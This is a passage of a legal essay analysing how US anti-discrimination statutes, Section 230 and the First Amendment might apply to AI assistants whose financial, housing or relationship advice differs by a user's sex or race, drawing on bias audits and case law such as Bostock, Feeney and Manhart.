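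The Fair Housing Act is broader, because some of its main provisions forbid an act no matter who commits it. Nobody may make a home "unavailable" to someone because of a protected characteristic, or publish a statement about a sale or rental that indicates a preference for one group, and courts have applied the second rule to newspapers. In the field audit by Wang and colleagues, Gemini tended to suggest neighborhoods with lower median incomes to women. A plaintiff could call this steering, the practice of guiding buyers toward some areas and away from others. Google would answer that it doesn't sell homes and that she could look wherever she liked. That defense seems strong when the assistant only lists five place names, but it would be much weaker for a property website whose assistant chose which listings she saw.

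Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal funds. A hospital that gives patients an assistant is almost certainly covered, and remains responsible even if it bought the model from someone else. OpenAI does not become a health program just because people ask ChatGPT about their health. The states set most insurance rules, which apply to insurers and the agents who sell for them.

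### Contracts and places open to the public

Three broader routes do not depend on the sector. The oldest is 42 U.S.C. 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866 and gives people of all races the same right to make and enforce contracts. Since 1991 it has also covered the benefits, privileges, terms and conditions of a contract. Anyone who subscribes to an assistant has a contract with its developer, and even a free user accepts terms of use. A Black subscriber who received worse answers because of her race could therefore argue that she had not received the same benefits as a white subscriber.

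She would face at least two obstacles. First, Section 1981 covers only intentional discrimination, and since *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020) a plaintiff must show that she would have been treated better but for her race. Second, some courts have read "benefits" narrowly in cases about shops. In *Arguello v. Conoco* (2003), a gas station clerk had insulted a customer with racial slurs, but a federal appeals court rejected her claim because she had completed her purchase. A developer would argue that its subscriber also got what she paid for, which was access to the model. The comparison is imperfect because answers are all that an assistant provides, while the clerk's manners were incidental to the sale of gas. Section 1981 would not help Claire, because it does not cover sex.

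Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, color, religion or national origin in hotels, restaurants, gas stations, theaters and other places of entertainment. It does not cover sex. The statute does not mention websites, and in *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003) a federal court in Virginia held that online chat rooms were not "places" within its meaning. The plaintiff, a Muslim subscriber, had complained that AOL failed to stop other users' anti-Muslim abuse. A plaintiff who wins under Title II can get a court order and legal fees but not damages.

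State public accommodation laws vary widely. Some list physical places, as Title II does. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act instead guarantees full and equal services in "all business establishments of every kind whatsoever", which includes businesses that exist only online. It lists sex, race, religion and several other traits, but courts treat these as examples. In *Candelore v. Tinder* (2018), a state appeals court allowed a claim against a dating app for charging subscribers aged 30 and over more than younger ones, though age is not listed.

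If Claire lives in California, the Unruh Act is probably her best route. Her $35 loss would not be too small, because in *Koire v. Metro Car Wash* (1985) the California Supreme Court applied the Act to "ladies' day" discounts at car washes and bars, where the sums were smaller. A successful plaintiff can recover at least $4,000 for each violation, so a company with millions of Californian users would have reason to take such claims seriously. Apart from disability claims, the Act generally covers only intentional discrimination, so it covers the versions in which the model uses Claire's stated or guessed sex, but not the income and same-answer versions. Both *Koire* and *Candelore* concerned prices, so a court would have to go further and hold that advice is a service which a business must provide equally, though it is hard to see what else an assistant's service could consist of.

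### What the advertising cases add

Courts have already dealt with Meta (formerly Facebook), which does not lend, insure or rent, but uses software to decide which of its users hear about loans, insurance and apartments.

Facebook reached its first major settlement in 2019, with civil rights groups including the National Fair Housing Alliance. It agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, employment and credit ads by age, sex or ZIP code. The settlement restricted advertisers' choices but left Facebook's delivery system unchanged. If an advertiser targets a million people but has the budget to reach only a tenth of them, Facebook's algorithms still determine which people see the ad.

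In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta over ad delivery as well. According to *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law*, the government alleged that Meta had intentionally discriminated and that its algorithms disproportionately showed Black users ads for homes in majority-Black ZIP codes and white users ads for homes in majority-white ones. The chapter also cites a 2020 audit in which ads for credit cards, loans and insurance went disproportionately to men.

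Meta settled at once, paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System. While a housing ad runs, the system compares the people who have seen it with everyone who was eligible to see it, by sex and by estimated race. If a group is underrepresented among those who have seen it, the system adjusts the ad's bids so that more of that group see it. In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets for the end of that year. The audience that saw an ad had to match the eligible audience to within 10% by sex for at least 91.7% of the larger housing ads, and by estimated race or ethnicity for at least 81% of them. Court supervision was set to run until June 27, 2026. Because the case settled, no judge ruled on the government's theory, and the agreement binds only Meta.

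In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman looking for insurance, said that Facebook had withheld insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. Facebook's tools let insurers choose audiences by both traits, and she alleged that its own delivery algorithm also relied on them. A trial judge dismissed the case, but the California Court of Appeal revived it. The court held that she had described intentional discrimination under the Unruh Act by a business that offers its services to the public, even though Facebook sold no insurance. The California Supreme Court declined to review the decision, and the case went back to the trial court. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, courts assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling established that such a claim can exist but did not determine whether Facebook had discriminated.

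The third case is even closer to the problem with assistants because it concerns steering that no advertiser asked for. Equal Rights Center's *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta steers for-profit college ads disproportionately to Black users and public college ads disproportionately to white users. The center, a civil rights group in Washington, sued under the District of Columbia's human rights and consumer protection statutes. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* explains the center's theory that Facebook and Instagram are public accommodations, that useful ads are part of what users get for joining, and that Meta therefore gives Black and white users service of different quality at the same price.

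Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising* reports that on July 24, 2025, the court refused to dismiss the case and let claims of both disparate treatment and disparate impact proceed. The District's law could therefore cover the income version of Claire's case, which the Unruh Act probably can't. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* still listed the case as ongoing in September 2025. The Equal Rights Center has yet to prove its allegations, and other courts are free to disagree with this trial court's decision.

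If the theory holds up in court, it applies easily to assistants. Meta can argue that people join Facebook to see their friends and that ads are incidental. That argument is weaker for an assistant, because someone who asks it about credit cards is there for the recommendation.

### Ads inside ChatGPT

Assistants now carry ads, which brings them closer to the Facebook cases. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a trial starting February 9, 2026, for logged-in American adults on the Free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go. The ads are labeled and appear below the answer, and OpenAI says they do not influence it. Anthropic has said it will keep Claude free of ads.

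*First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement at launch that it matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and past interactions with ads. By late August, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a narrower method that uses the current topic and leaves out past chats and memories. OpenAI may not apply the same rule in every country. The narrower method reduces the risk that a months-old remark about maternity leave affects which card Claire sees advertised, but clues in the current conversation could still affect it.

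*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the selection as a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In a common version of this design, the system multiplies each bid by an estimate of the ad's relevance, and the ad with the highest score wins. The winner pays just enough to have beaten the runner-up. Suppose the issuer of a no-fee card bids $3, a rival bids $2, and the system rates the rival's ad at 0.9 for everyone. If the system rates the no-fee card's ad at 0.7 for Daniel, that ad scores 2.1 against the rival's 1.8, and he sees it. If it rates the same ad at 0.5 for Claire, the ad scores 1.5, and she sees the rival's. Each advertiser bid the same amount for both users, so any discrimination would lie in the platform's relevance estimates.

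Advertisers can influence that estimate by writing "context hints", short descriptions of the needs and situations their product suits. *CHO-Bench* (2026) tested the effect with substitute ranking models. For ads that had appeared in ChatGPT, hints describing the intended type of customer raised the chance of being ranked first from 17.8% to about 24%. Only one advertiser at a time had hints in this simulation, and OpenAI's own system may respond differently. But the result suggests how an advertiser might get around a ban on targeting by sex. A hint such as "for men starting their careers" would let it target men roughly as Facebook's menus once did, unless OpenAI's rules or filters caught it.

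In October 2026, the Brookings analysis *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examined who sees ChatGPT's ads. The three researchers had published the underlying study with Ro Encarnación in August, and Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes its results. The team ran a "sock puppet" audit, in which they created 91 fake accounts and recorded what each one received. The accounts represented people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighborhood data. More than 127,000 conversations produced 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

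Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to get ads, whatever their race. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of an ad by 0.98. If that ratio held throughout, an extra $30,000 would cut the odds by about 45%, since 0.98³⁰ is roughly 0.55. The team found no statistically significant relationship between race and ads, but cautions that its sample was too small to settle the matter. The team also could not say why income mattered. OpenAI might have treated the accounts differently, advertisers might have valued them differently, or the conversations on them might have been of different kinds.

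None of this is evidence of unlawful discrimination. Income is not a protected characteristic under the main federal statutes. The plaintiffs in the Facebook cases also complained of missing valuable ads, whereas here the poorer accounts saw more ads of all kinds, mostly for consumer goods. The legally interesting comparison would be between groups that see different credit, job or housing ads, and it is becoming possible. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opened the platform to some financial advertising by August. Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising*, which uses the marketing company's own sample, ranks the lender SoFi first among all advertisers, with 7.1% of the ads. SoFi is a creditor, so the credit statute applies to it wherever it advertises.

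A 2025 Utah law regulates mental health chatbots more directly. It bars suppliers from using what a user types to decide which ads to show or how to present them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*. Enforcing a rule like this doesn't require proving what the system inferred about the user.

### Section 230

Even if a statute covers the assistant, its developer has two possible defenses. The first is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It has no exception for civil rights claims. In 2008 a federal appeals court used it to protect the classified-ads website Craigslist, whose users had posted housing ads with phrases such as "no minorities".

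The protection ends where the company helps to create the unlawful content. Also in 2008, another appeals court held that Roommates.com was not immune for making people state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, or for matching them on the answers. The site was immune for what users wrote in an open comment box. (The same court later decided that the Fair Housing Act does not apply to choosing a roommate, so the website won.) The *Liapes* court followed this reasoning and found that Facebook had itself contributed to the alleged discrimination by designing the tools that sorted people by age and sex. Meta also raised Section 230 in the Equal Rights Center case, and the judge found "none of Defendant's arguments persuasive", according to Equal Rights Center's *Behind the Scenes*.

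A developer seeking immunity for its model's text would argue that the model only rearranges what other people have written. The training data came from third parties, the user supplied the prompt, and search engines have long had protection for the snippets they extract from websites. The argument is most plausible when an assistant quotes or closely summarizes a page it has just retrieved.

The Section 230 defense seems weak for an ordinary recommendation. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, and a model that writes a new paragraph for Claire is at least partly responsible for it. Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI which generates content goes beyond selecting and digesting what others have provided. His remark has no legal force, but the two members of Congress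 who wrote Section 230, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said that it does not cover generative AI.

The developer's second problem is that Claire objects to the model choosing the fee card because of her sex, not to what the card says, which may be accurate. Courts disagree about whether selection counts as publishing. Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2024 decision in which the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that a social media company's recommendations were its own expression, and so outside Section 230. It also discusses *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York trial court let claims proceed partly because the defendants had allegedly targeted content by users' age rather than by what they had watched or searched for. But in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a different federal appeals court ruled that arranging other people's posts by algorithm is ordinary publishing and therefore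 protected. The disagreement matters a good deal for ads in ChatGPT, which advertisers write and OpenAI selects, but less for the answers, because the model writes those as well as selecting them.

### Free speech

The second defense is the First Amendment. Recommendations are words, and the amendment protects readers' right to receive information as well as speakers' right to give it. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not use its public accommodation law to make a web designer create wedding websites whose message she rejected. A developer might argue that an order to change its model's answers would likewise force it to speak.

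Courts have not even settled whether a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. The company argued that free speech protections barred her claims. In May 2025 the federal district court refused to dismiss them on that ground, but left the company free to raise the defense again. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court won't decide the question in this case.

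Even if the chatbot's answer is speech, a claim like Claire's differs from the one in *303 Creative*, where the designer said she would work with clients of any sexual orientation and objected only to a particular message. The developer in Claire's case has no objection to recommending the no-fee card, because its model recommended that card to Daniel, and only the customer was different. To rely on the decision, the company would have to say that it wishes to tell women one thing and men another, which few companies would want to argue in public.

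*Pittsburgh Press v. Human Relations Commission* (1973) also favors the plaintiff, at least for jobs and credit. A newspaper printed job ads under separate headings for men and women, and the Supreme Court upheld an order to stop. The headings were the paper's own words, but they promoted illegal hiring. That reasoning covers an assistant that helps a lender or employer discriminate. It is less useful against general advice, since a woman who takes out a card with an annual fee is not taking part in anything illegal.

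A developer's position is probably strongest on subjects such as politics, religion and literature, where a court would have to compare the opinions in two answers to decide whether they were equal. It is weaker when the chatbot recommends one of two cards and arithmetic shows which is cheaper.

The two defenses also conflict. Section 230 protects information that came from somebody else, while a developer claiming free speech normally says that the words, or the choice of them, are its own. Companies can and do plead inconsistent defenses. But the Philadelphia court based its conclusion about Section 230 on the idea that recommendations are a platform's own expression, so a developer that succeeds with one defense may weaken the other.

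### A bank's assistant and a general one

Suppose Claire puts her question to an assistant that a bank has built for its website on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The bank is a creditor, and she is a prospective applicant asking about its cards. If the assistant steers her to a worse card because she is a woman, the bank faces a claim under the credit statute and state law, and blaming the software would help it little. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a grieving passenger wrong information about discounted fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. The decision has no authority in the United States, but American courts also hold businesses responsible for what they tell customers through their own websites.

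The bank could also argue that, because the model belongs to another company, the answer is information from "another" content provider under Section 230. That would be surprising, because a bank could then escape responsibility for its own sales advice by buying it from another company. The bank also writes the system prompt, selects the products the assistant may discuss and supplies the customer's data, which makes it a partial author of the answer.

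The developer is less exposed to liability here. Under Regulation B, a creditor is usually someone who takes part in the decision to lend, which the developer normally does not do, and selling a model to a bank is not obviously the same as referring customers to one. A plaintiff might still sue the developer as the bank's agent, or in California under a provision that extends liability to anyone who aids discrimination. The plaintiff would want to show that the developer knew of the problem or built the feature that caused it.

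If Claire asks ChatGPT itself about banks, the issuer of the fee card is not liable for the answer, because it did not write it, pay for it or know about it. The natural defendant is instead OpenAI. Since OpenAI is not a lender, her claim would rest on a public accommodation law such as California's or the District of Columbia's. In a state whose law covers only physical places, she may have no discrimination claim, even if she can prove that the model used her sex.

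Apps that work inside the chat fall between these cases. When Intuit's Credit Karma shows Claire credit cards in ChatGPT and helps her apply, it is referring her to creditors. It does this regularly, so Regulation B probably covers it. Whether the rule also covers OpenAI would depend on how much of the matching its model does. If the model only opens the app when she asks, OpenAI resembles the owner of a shopping mall with a bank branch in it. But if the model reads her bank balance, picks one of the cards and tells her to apply, she could reasonably argue that OpenAI made the referral too.

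## When is a different answer disparate treatment?

Where a law does cover an assistant's answers, a plaintiff like Claire must prove that the company intentionally treated her worse because of her sex. The Supreme Court has mostly defined what that means in employment cases under Title VII, which does not cover her question about credit cards. Courts often borrow from those cases, within limits, when they interpret other discrimination laws. In *Potential Application of Bostock v. Clayton County to Other Civil Rights Statutes*, a report for Congress, Back and Cole (2021) note that *Bostock*, the best-known of the cases, relied on Title VII's wording and causation standard. It is therefore a safer guide to statutes that share both.

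### Changing one thing at a time

In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay is a form of sex discrimination under Title VII, even though the statute does not mention sexual orientation. Gerald Bostock, a child welfare worker, lost his job soon after he joined a gay softball league. The Court used the but-for test of causation, which means changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. If his employer would have kept a woman who, like Bostock, was attracted to men, his sex was a but-for cause of the firing. Sex does not have to be the only or main cause.

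A counterfactual audit is nearly the same as the but-for test. In the stated-sex version of the credit card example, replacing "woman" with "man" changes the recommended card, so Claire's sex is a but-for cause even if the model also considered her spending. In the income version, the replacement changes nothing, so a claim of disparate treatment fails at once.

The guessed-sex version is harder because the model acts on Claire's name. Suppose a court asks what would have happened if Claire were a man with the same name. He would also get the fee card, because the model would classify him as a woman, so Claire's sex seems to make no difference. If the court also imagines a man's name, the card changes. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* criticizes tests that change a single attribute as brittle, and this case is a good example.

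The parties in *Bostock* argued about what to hold constant. The employers wanted to compare Bostock with a woman attracted to women, which changes his sex but keeps his sexual orientation the same. The Court changed only his sex and kept his attraction to men. Claire would probably defeat a developer who cited that ruling to argue that she should be compared with a man called Claire. The Court also imagined a job application form with a single box for anyone who is either Black or Catholic. An employer who rejected everyone who ticked the box would break the law without learning any applicant's race or religion, because the rule itself depends on those traits. A model that recommends the fee card to users it classifies as women applies a similar rule, using the name only as evidence of sex.

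The Court also stressed that Title VII protects individuals, not groups. An employer who fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine has broken the law twice, even if it treats men and women equally as groups. Audits that report averages can miss such violations. OpenAI's measure of stereotyping in ChatGPT offsets differences in one direction against differences in the other, so a model that steered women toward the worse card on half of all prompts, and men toward it on the other half, would score zero, even though each of those answers could be disparate treatment.

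### What counts as intent

Making batteries at Johnson Controls exposed workers to lead, which can harm a fetus. The company barred women from the jobs with the highest exposure unless they had medical proof of infertility. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court held that this was explicit sex discrimination, although the company said it wanted to protect unborn children. A policy that openly classifies people by sex is disparate treatment even without ill will toward women. The employer's only defense was the narrow one that sex was a genuine qualification for the job.

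Intent is much harder to prove when a rule is neutral on its face. Massachusetts gave military veterans absolute lifetime priority for many civil service jobs when over 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, argued that legislators must have intended a consequence so easy to foresee. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Court accepted that they could foresee it but ruled against her. It held that a discriminatory purpose means acting at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. An inevitable harm can support an inference of intent, but the Court would not treat that inference as proof. *Feeney* concerned constitutional limits on government, but courts also use its definition of intent in cases against private companies.

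If a bank uses the system prompt to instruct a model to recommend the fee card to women, *Johnson Controls* applies almost exactly. A well-meaning reason, such as wanting women to earn more cash back, would not help the bank. Basing the recommendation on salary is closer to *Feeney*. The developer can predict that the model will recommend the fee card to more women than men, but that isn't why the developer has it consider salary.

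### When no person chose the difference

The most likely case lies between these two. A model learns from its training data to answer women differently, though no employee wrote the rule, wanted it or knew about it. This differs from the case of the hypothetical employer, who designed the form with the box on it.

*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* asks whose intent should matter: that of the people whose decisions ended up in the training data, the developers who chose the data and tested the system, or the users. If a plaintiff has to identify someone in one of these groups who meant to disadvantage her, she will nearly always lose, and a company could avoid liability by not looking closely at what its model does.

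Scholars have proposed several ways around this. Yavar Bathaee would replace intent with negligence or strict liability for opaque systems. His standard would depend on how risky and how transparent the system is, and on how closely people supervise it. This would help Claire, who could argue that a careful company would have tested for sex differences in financial advice. But judges can't easily read negligence into a statute they have long understood to require intent, so Congress or a state legislature would probably have to act.

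Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions, and would hold the people and companies who use them to objective standards of conduct. Employers are already liable for much of what their staff do at work. But when an employer is liable for a biased manager, the manager had a motive, and comparing software to an employee does not give the software one.

A court could also infer intent from effects. Justice Thurgood Marshall proposed something similar in his dissent in *Feeney*, where he would have made the government prove that sex played no part in a neutral policy if the policy's foreseeable effect was extremely lopsided. The majority disagreed, and the Court has since become more reluctant to draw such inferences. Aziz Huq has proposed design and transparency duties that apply before anyone uses a system. These would avoid the question of intent but would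 not compensate Claire.

Another possible reading needs no new legislation. The test under *Johnson Controls* is how a policy classifies people, not the motive behind it. On this view, a company that deliberately releases a system intends the classifications the system makes, just as an employer intends the contents of a policy it adopts without reading. The weakness is that the company chose to release the model but did not choose this rule, so a judge could reasonably see the sex difference as a defect rather than a policy.

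Many cases may therefore depend on what the company knew. *Feeney* defines purpose to include a course of action that the decision-maker "selected or reaffirmed". Suppose a developer's own audit shows that the word "woman" changes the card, and the developer releases the model anyway because a repair would delay the launch. Its lawyers would say that it acted in spite of the difference. Claire's lawyers would answer that *Feeney* reserves that defense for neutral rules, and that the company knowingly kept a rule that uses sex. Her argument seems stronger, but accepting it would give companies a reason not to run audits.

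### Right and wrong guesses

A guess about an applicant's religion can be enough to make an employer liable. The clothing chain Abercrombie & Fitch rejected Samantha Elauf, who wore a headscarf to her interview. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, an assistant manager believed, but did not know, that Elauf wore it for religious reasons, and a district manager told the assistant manager not to hire her because headwear broke the company's dress code. In *EEOC v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2015), the Supreme Court held that Title VII prohibits certain motives regardless of what the employer knows. An employer who rejects an applicant to avoid making a religious accommodation can be liable even if it has only "an unsubstantiated suspicion" that the applicant needs one, according to the opinion as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

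The model's guess about Claire's sex is roughly this kind of suspicion. The company can't defend itself by saying that she never told the assistant her sex, or that the model was only 70% sure. She still has to show that the guess affected the card, because *Abercrombie* requires proof of motive, though not of knowledge.

The law is less settled when the guess is wrong. Suppose Daniel has been asking about maternity clothes for his wife, and the model wrongly infers that he is a woman and gives him the fee card. Title VII forbids discrimination because of "such individual's" sex, and some trial courts have dismissed claims by people whose employers were mistaken about their race or religion. Those courts point out that the Americans with Disabilities Act expressly protects people whom an employer regards as disabled, while Title VII has no such clause. Other courts, and the federal agency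 that enforces Title VII, have allowed these claims.

Crowell & Moring's law firm commentary, *The Supreme Court Clarifies That an Employer’s Motivation Is Determinative*, reads *Abercrombie* as settling the dispute in the employee's favor, so that a person need not belong to the religion. That may go too far. In the Court's own example, an employer who rejects an applicant because it suspects the applicant keeps the Sabbath breaks the law if the applicant actually needs Saturdays off. A free speech case, *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), helps Daniel more. A police officer was collecting a campaign sign for his mother when colleagues saw him, and his superiors demoted him because they thought he supported the candidate. The Court let him sue because their motive was the same as if they had been right.

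Daniel also has a problem with causation, because a woman with his chat history would have got the same card. The question matters in practice for assistants because models sometimes guess wrong, as the experiments with scripted conversations showed.

### When the generalization is true

The Supreme Court has rejected an argument similar to one a company might make, that its model uses sex because sex is informative. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the department had required women to pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average and so draw more from it. Nobody disputed the statistic, but the Court ruled against the department because any individual woman might pay the higher contributions and die as early as a man. As the Court later described the case in *Bostock*, it made no difference that the policy aimed to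 treat the sexes equally as groups.

In the same-answer version of the credit card example, women are more likely than men to spend under $9,500 a year by card. A model with only this information could improve its average accuracy by recommending the no-fee card to women and the fee card to men. But a woman who spends $12,000 would then earn $120 in cash back, instead of the $145 she would have had after the fee with the other card. Under *Manhart*, being right about most women does not justify applying the rule to her.

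This matters for language models because they learn whatever regularities help predict their training data. It also weakens the most innocent explanation for the effect of the label "woman" on GPT-5.2's investment advice, which is that sex serves as a rough sign of risk tolerance. A California court has applied similar reasoning to an online service. In *Candelore v. Tinder*, the company argued that younger people have less money to spend, and the court rejected this as a generalization about age that did not justify charging every older subscriber more.

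### Different but no worse

Under *Bostock*, discriminating against someone means treating that person worse than others in a similar situation. A different answer is therefore not disparate treatment unless it is worse for the user, but the harm can be small. The St. Louis police moved a sergeant, Jatonya Muldrow, out of an intelligence unit and gave her job to a man. She kept her rank and pay but lost regular hours, a take-home car and some prestige. Lower courts dismissed her sex discrimination claim because they did not consider the harm significant. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court reinstated the claim and held that an employee must show only "some harm" to a term or condition of employment.

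If courts apply that standard to assistants, Claire's $35 clearly meets it. Many of the differences researchers have measured, such as Gemini recommending lower-fee cards to women, are harder to classify. GPT-5.2 recommended a slightly lower share of stocks to users labeled "woman", which reduces their expected wealth but also their risk.

Because the law protects individuals, the legal answer can differ from one user to the next. A model that recommends the fee card to women and the no-fee card to men treats women differently because of their sex, but not all of them lose money. Compared with having the no-fee card, a woman who spends $6,000 a year loses $35, while a woman who spends $12,000 gains $25.

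Justice Brett Kavanaugh would have gone further in *Muldrow* and held that transferring an employee because of race or sex is discrimination even if the employee shows no other harm. Applied to assistants, that view would make almost any answer that depended on the user's sex suspect, including some that users want. But if a user asks for women's haircuts, it would be odd to call the assistant's compliance an injury, since the user requested the difference.

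### Men as plaintiffs

The rule that injures Claire also injures a man who spends $12,000 a year, because the no-fee card leaves him $25 worse off, and he has the same rights as she does. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that her employer had denied her a promotion and then demoted her, and that gay colleagues had got both the promotion and her old job. A federal appeals court rejected her claim because it required plaintiffs from majority groups to produce extra evidence that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously abolished that requirement. State law can also protect men and women equally, and the plaintiff in the California case about "ladies' day" discounts was a man.

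Some of the largest sex differences in recent audits are to men's disadvantage. For *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) built GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 scenarios in which users describe something bad they did and ask whether it was reasonable. Each scenario has one version from a man and one from a woman. In one scenario, the user has diverted money meant for a shared beekeeping business and told a partner to trust the decision. The researchers gave both versions to ten models, and another model, Gemini 3 Pro, rated the answers on qualities such as punitive wording, empathy and whether they placed all the blame on the user.

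In the scenarios about couples, answers to men assigned full blame about 23 percentage points more often on average than answers to women. GPT-5.4 assigned full blame in 90.2% of its answers to men and 67.9% of its answers to women. For public disputes, such as taking credit for a colleague's work, the average gap was about 6 points. The results barely changed when GPT-5.4 rated the answers instead, and human readers who did not know the user's sex mostly agreed with the ratings. The researchers ran each prompt only once, and newer versions have replaced several of the models tested.

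The larger figure exaggerates how much the user's own sex matters. In the scenarios about couples, the man has a girlfriend and the woman has a boyfriend, so both people's sexes change at once. The employers in *Bostock* wanted this kind of comparison, which holds sexual orientation constant, and the Court rejected it. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) changed the two sexes separately in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*. They rewrote 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and gave them to four smaller models. When the person asking was a woman, the odds that the model blamed her were 9% to 52% lower, depending on the model. When the other party was a woman, the odds that the model blamed the person asking were 2.7 to 9.2 times as high, and this effect was about the same for men and women asking.

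A man therefore has a weaker complaint than the 23-point gap suggests. If the model blames him because his opponent is a woman, it would also have blamed a woman in his place, so his own sex is not a but-for cause. The public disputes in GAMA-Bench, which never state the other party's sex, are a better guide to the effect of his own. Other estimates are smaller still. *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a November 2026 paper that found a difference of 0.16 points on a seven-point scale of fault.

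No statute specifically regulates relationship advice, and the federal sector laws don't cover it. A Californian could sue under the Unruh Act, but he would have to persuade a court that a sterner tone is a worse service, even though it might be more useful to someone who has behaved badly.

### When a proxy counts as treatment

A company that withholds users' sex from its model may still give the model a proxy for sex. Courts treat the use of a proxy as disparate treatment when someone chose it for its connection to the protected trait. In 1910, for example, Oklahoma exempted anyone whose ancestors could vote in 1866 from its voter literacy test, which in practice meant white people. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1915, and *Feeney* cites the case as an example of an obvious pretext.

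A feature can also overlap with a group so closely that a court will treat the two as the same. As Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a 1993 case, "A tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews." Correlation alone is not enough. In *Feeney*, 47% of Massachusetts men over 18 were veterans, compared with 0.8% of women, but the veterans' preference also disadvantaged nearly 1.9 million men who had never served, and it had the obvious purpose of rewarding military service. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), the Court likewise held that firing a man to stop him from qualifying for a pension was not in itself age discrimination, because years of service and age are different. It added that an employer who used pension status to identify older workers might well be discriminating by age.

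By this reasoning, Claire's salary is like veteran status, while her first name is only a stand-in for her sex. (Names also hint at age and race, which hardly helps the company.) Statistics can make the distinction more precise. If X is the feature, S is sex and Y is the outcome that the model is trying to predict, X matters only as a stand-in for sex when

P(Y | X, S) = P(Y | S).

A feature is a pure proxy for sex if it adds nothing to the model's prediction once the model knows the person's sex. The name Claire is a pure proxy if women called Claire spend the same by card as other women. Salary is not one if, among both women and men, low earners are refused cards more often than high earners. Courts do not use this test, but it distinguishes fairly well between a real reason and a stand-in for sex. Hesitant wording probably falls in between, since it may reflect real uncertainty about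 money and also be more common among women.

Even when a proxy is pure, intent remains a problem, and the federal lending regulator's statement on proxies also depends on whether the lender meant to favor or disfavor a group. A model can find proxies unaided because, as *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* explains, citing Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, a proxy helps an AI system predict what its designers asked it to predict. If no person chose the proxy or knew about it, a plaintiff will usually find it easier to allege disparate impact, where that theory is available, than disparate treatment.

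### From an audit to one plaintiff

A well-run counterfactual audit can prove that a model gives different answers when only the user's sex changes. That is strong evidence for a government agency that alleges a general pattern of discrimination, or for a plaintiff who wants a court to order changes, but it is weaker evidence about any one person. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man on death row relied on a study of Georgia murder cases that found much higher odds of a death sentence when the victim was white. The Supreme Court assumed the study was sound but still ruled against him, because the study did not show that anyone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose.

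Claire would face a version of this problem. Suppose an audit finds that a model recommends the fee card to 60% of women and 50% of men who send identical messages. Claire got the fee card, but she might have got it anyway. If being a woman never makes the fee card less likely, the chance that her sex made the difference is

(0.60 − 0.50) / 0.60 ≈ 17%.

Plaintiffs in civil cases have to show that their account is more likely true than not. On this calculation, Claire could do that from the audit alone only if women got the fee card more than twice as often as men.

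Running her own conversation again as a man would be more informative, but one rerun can mislead because chance alone can change a verdict. In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, changing one party's sex changed 10.7% of GPT-5 mini's verdicts, 3,502 in women's favor and 1,326 against them. Chance should change verdicts about equally often in each direction. If every change against women was due to chance, then roughly as many of the changes in women's favor were too, and sex explains the rest, about 62% of them. The same calculation gives 43% for another model, Qwen-32B. A person with one such change would narrowly meet the legal standard with GPT-5 mini but not with Qwen-32B.

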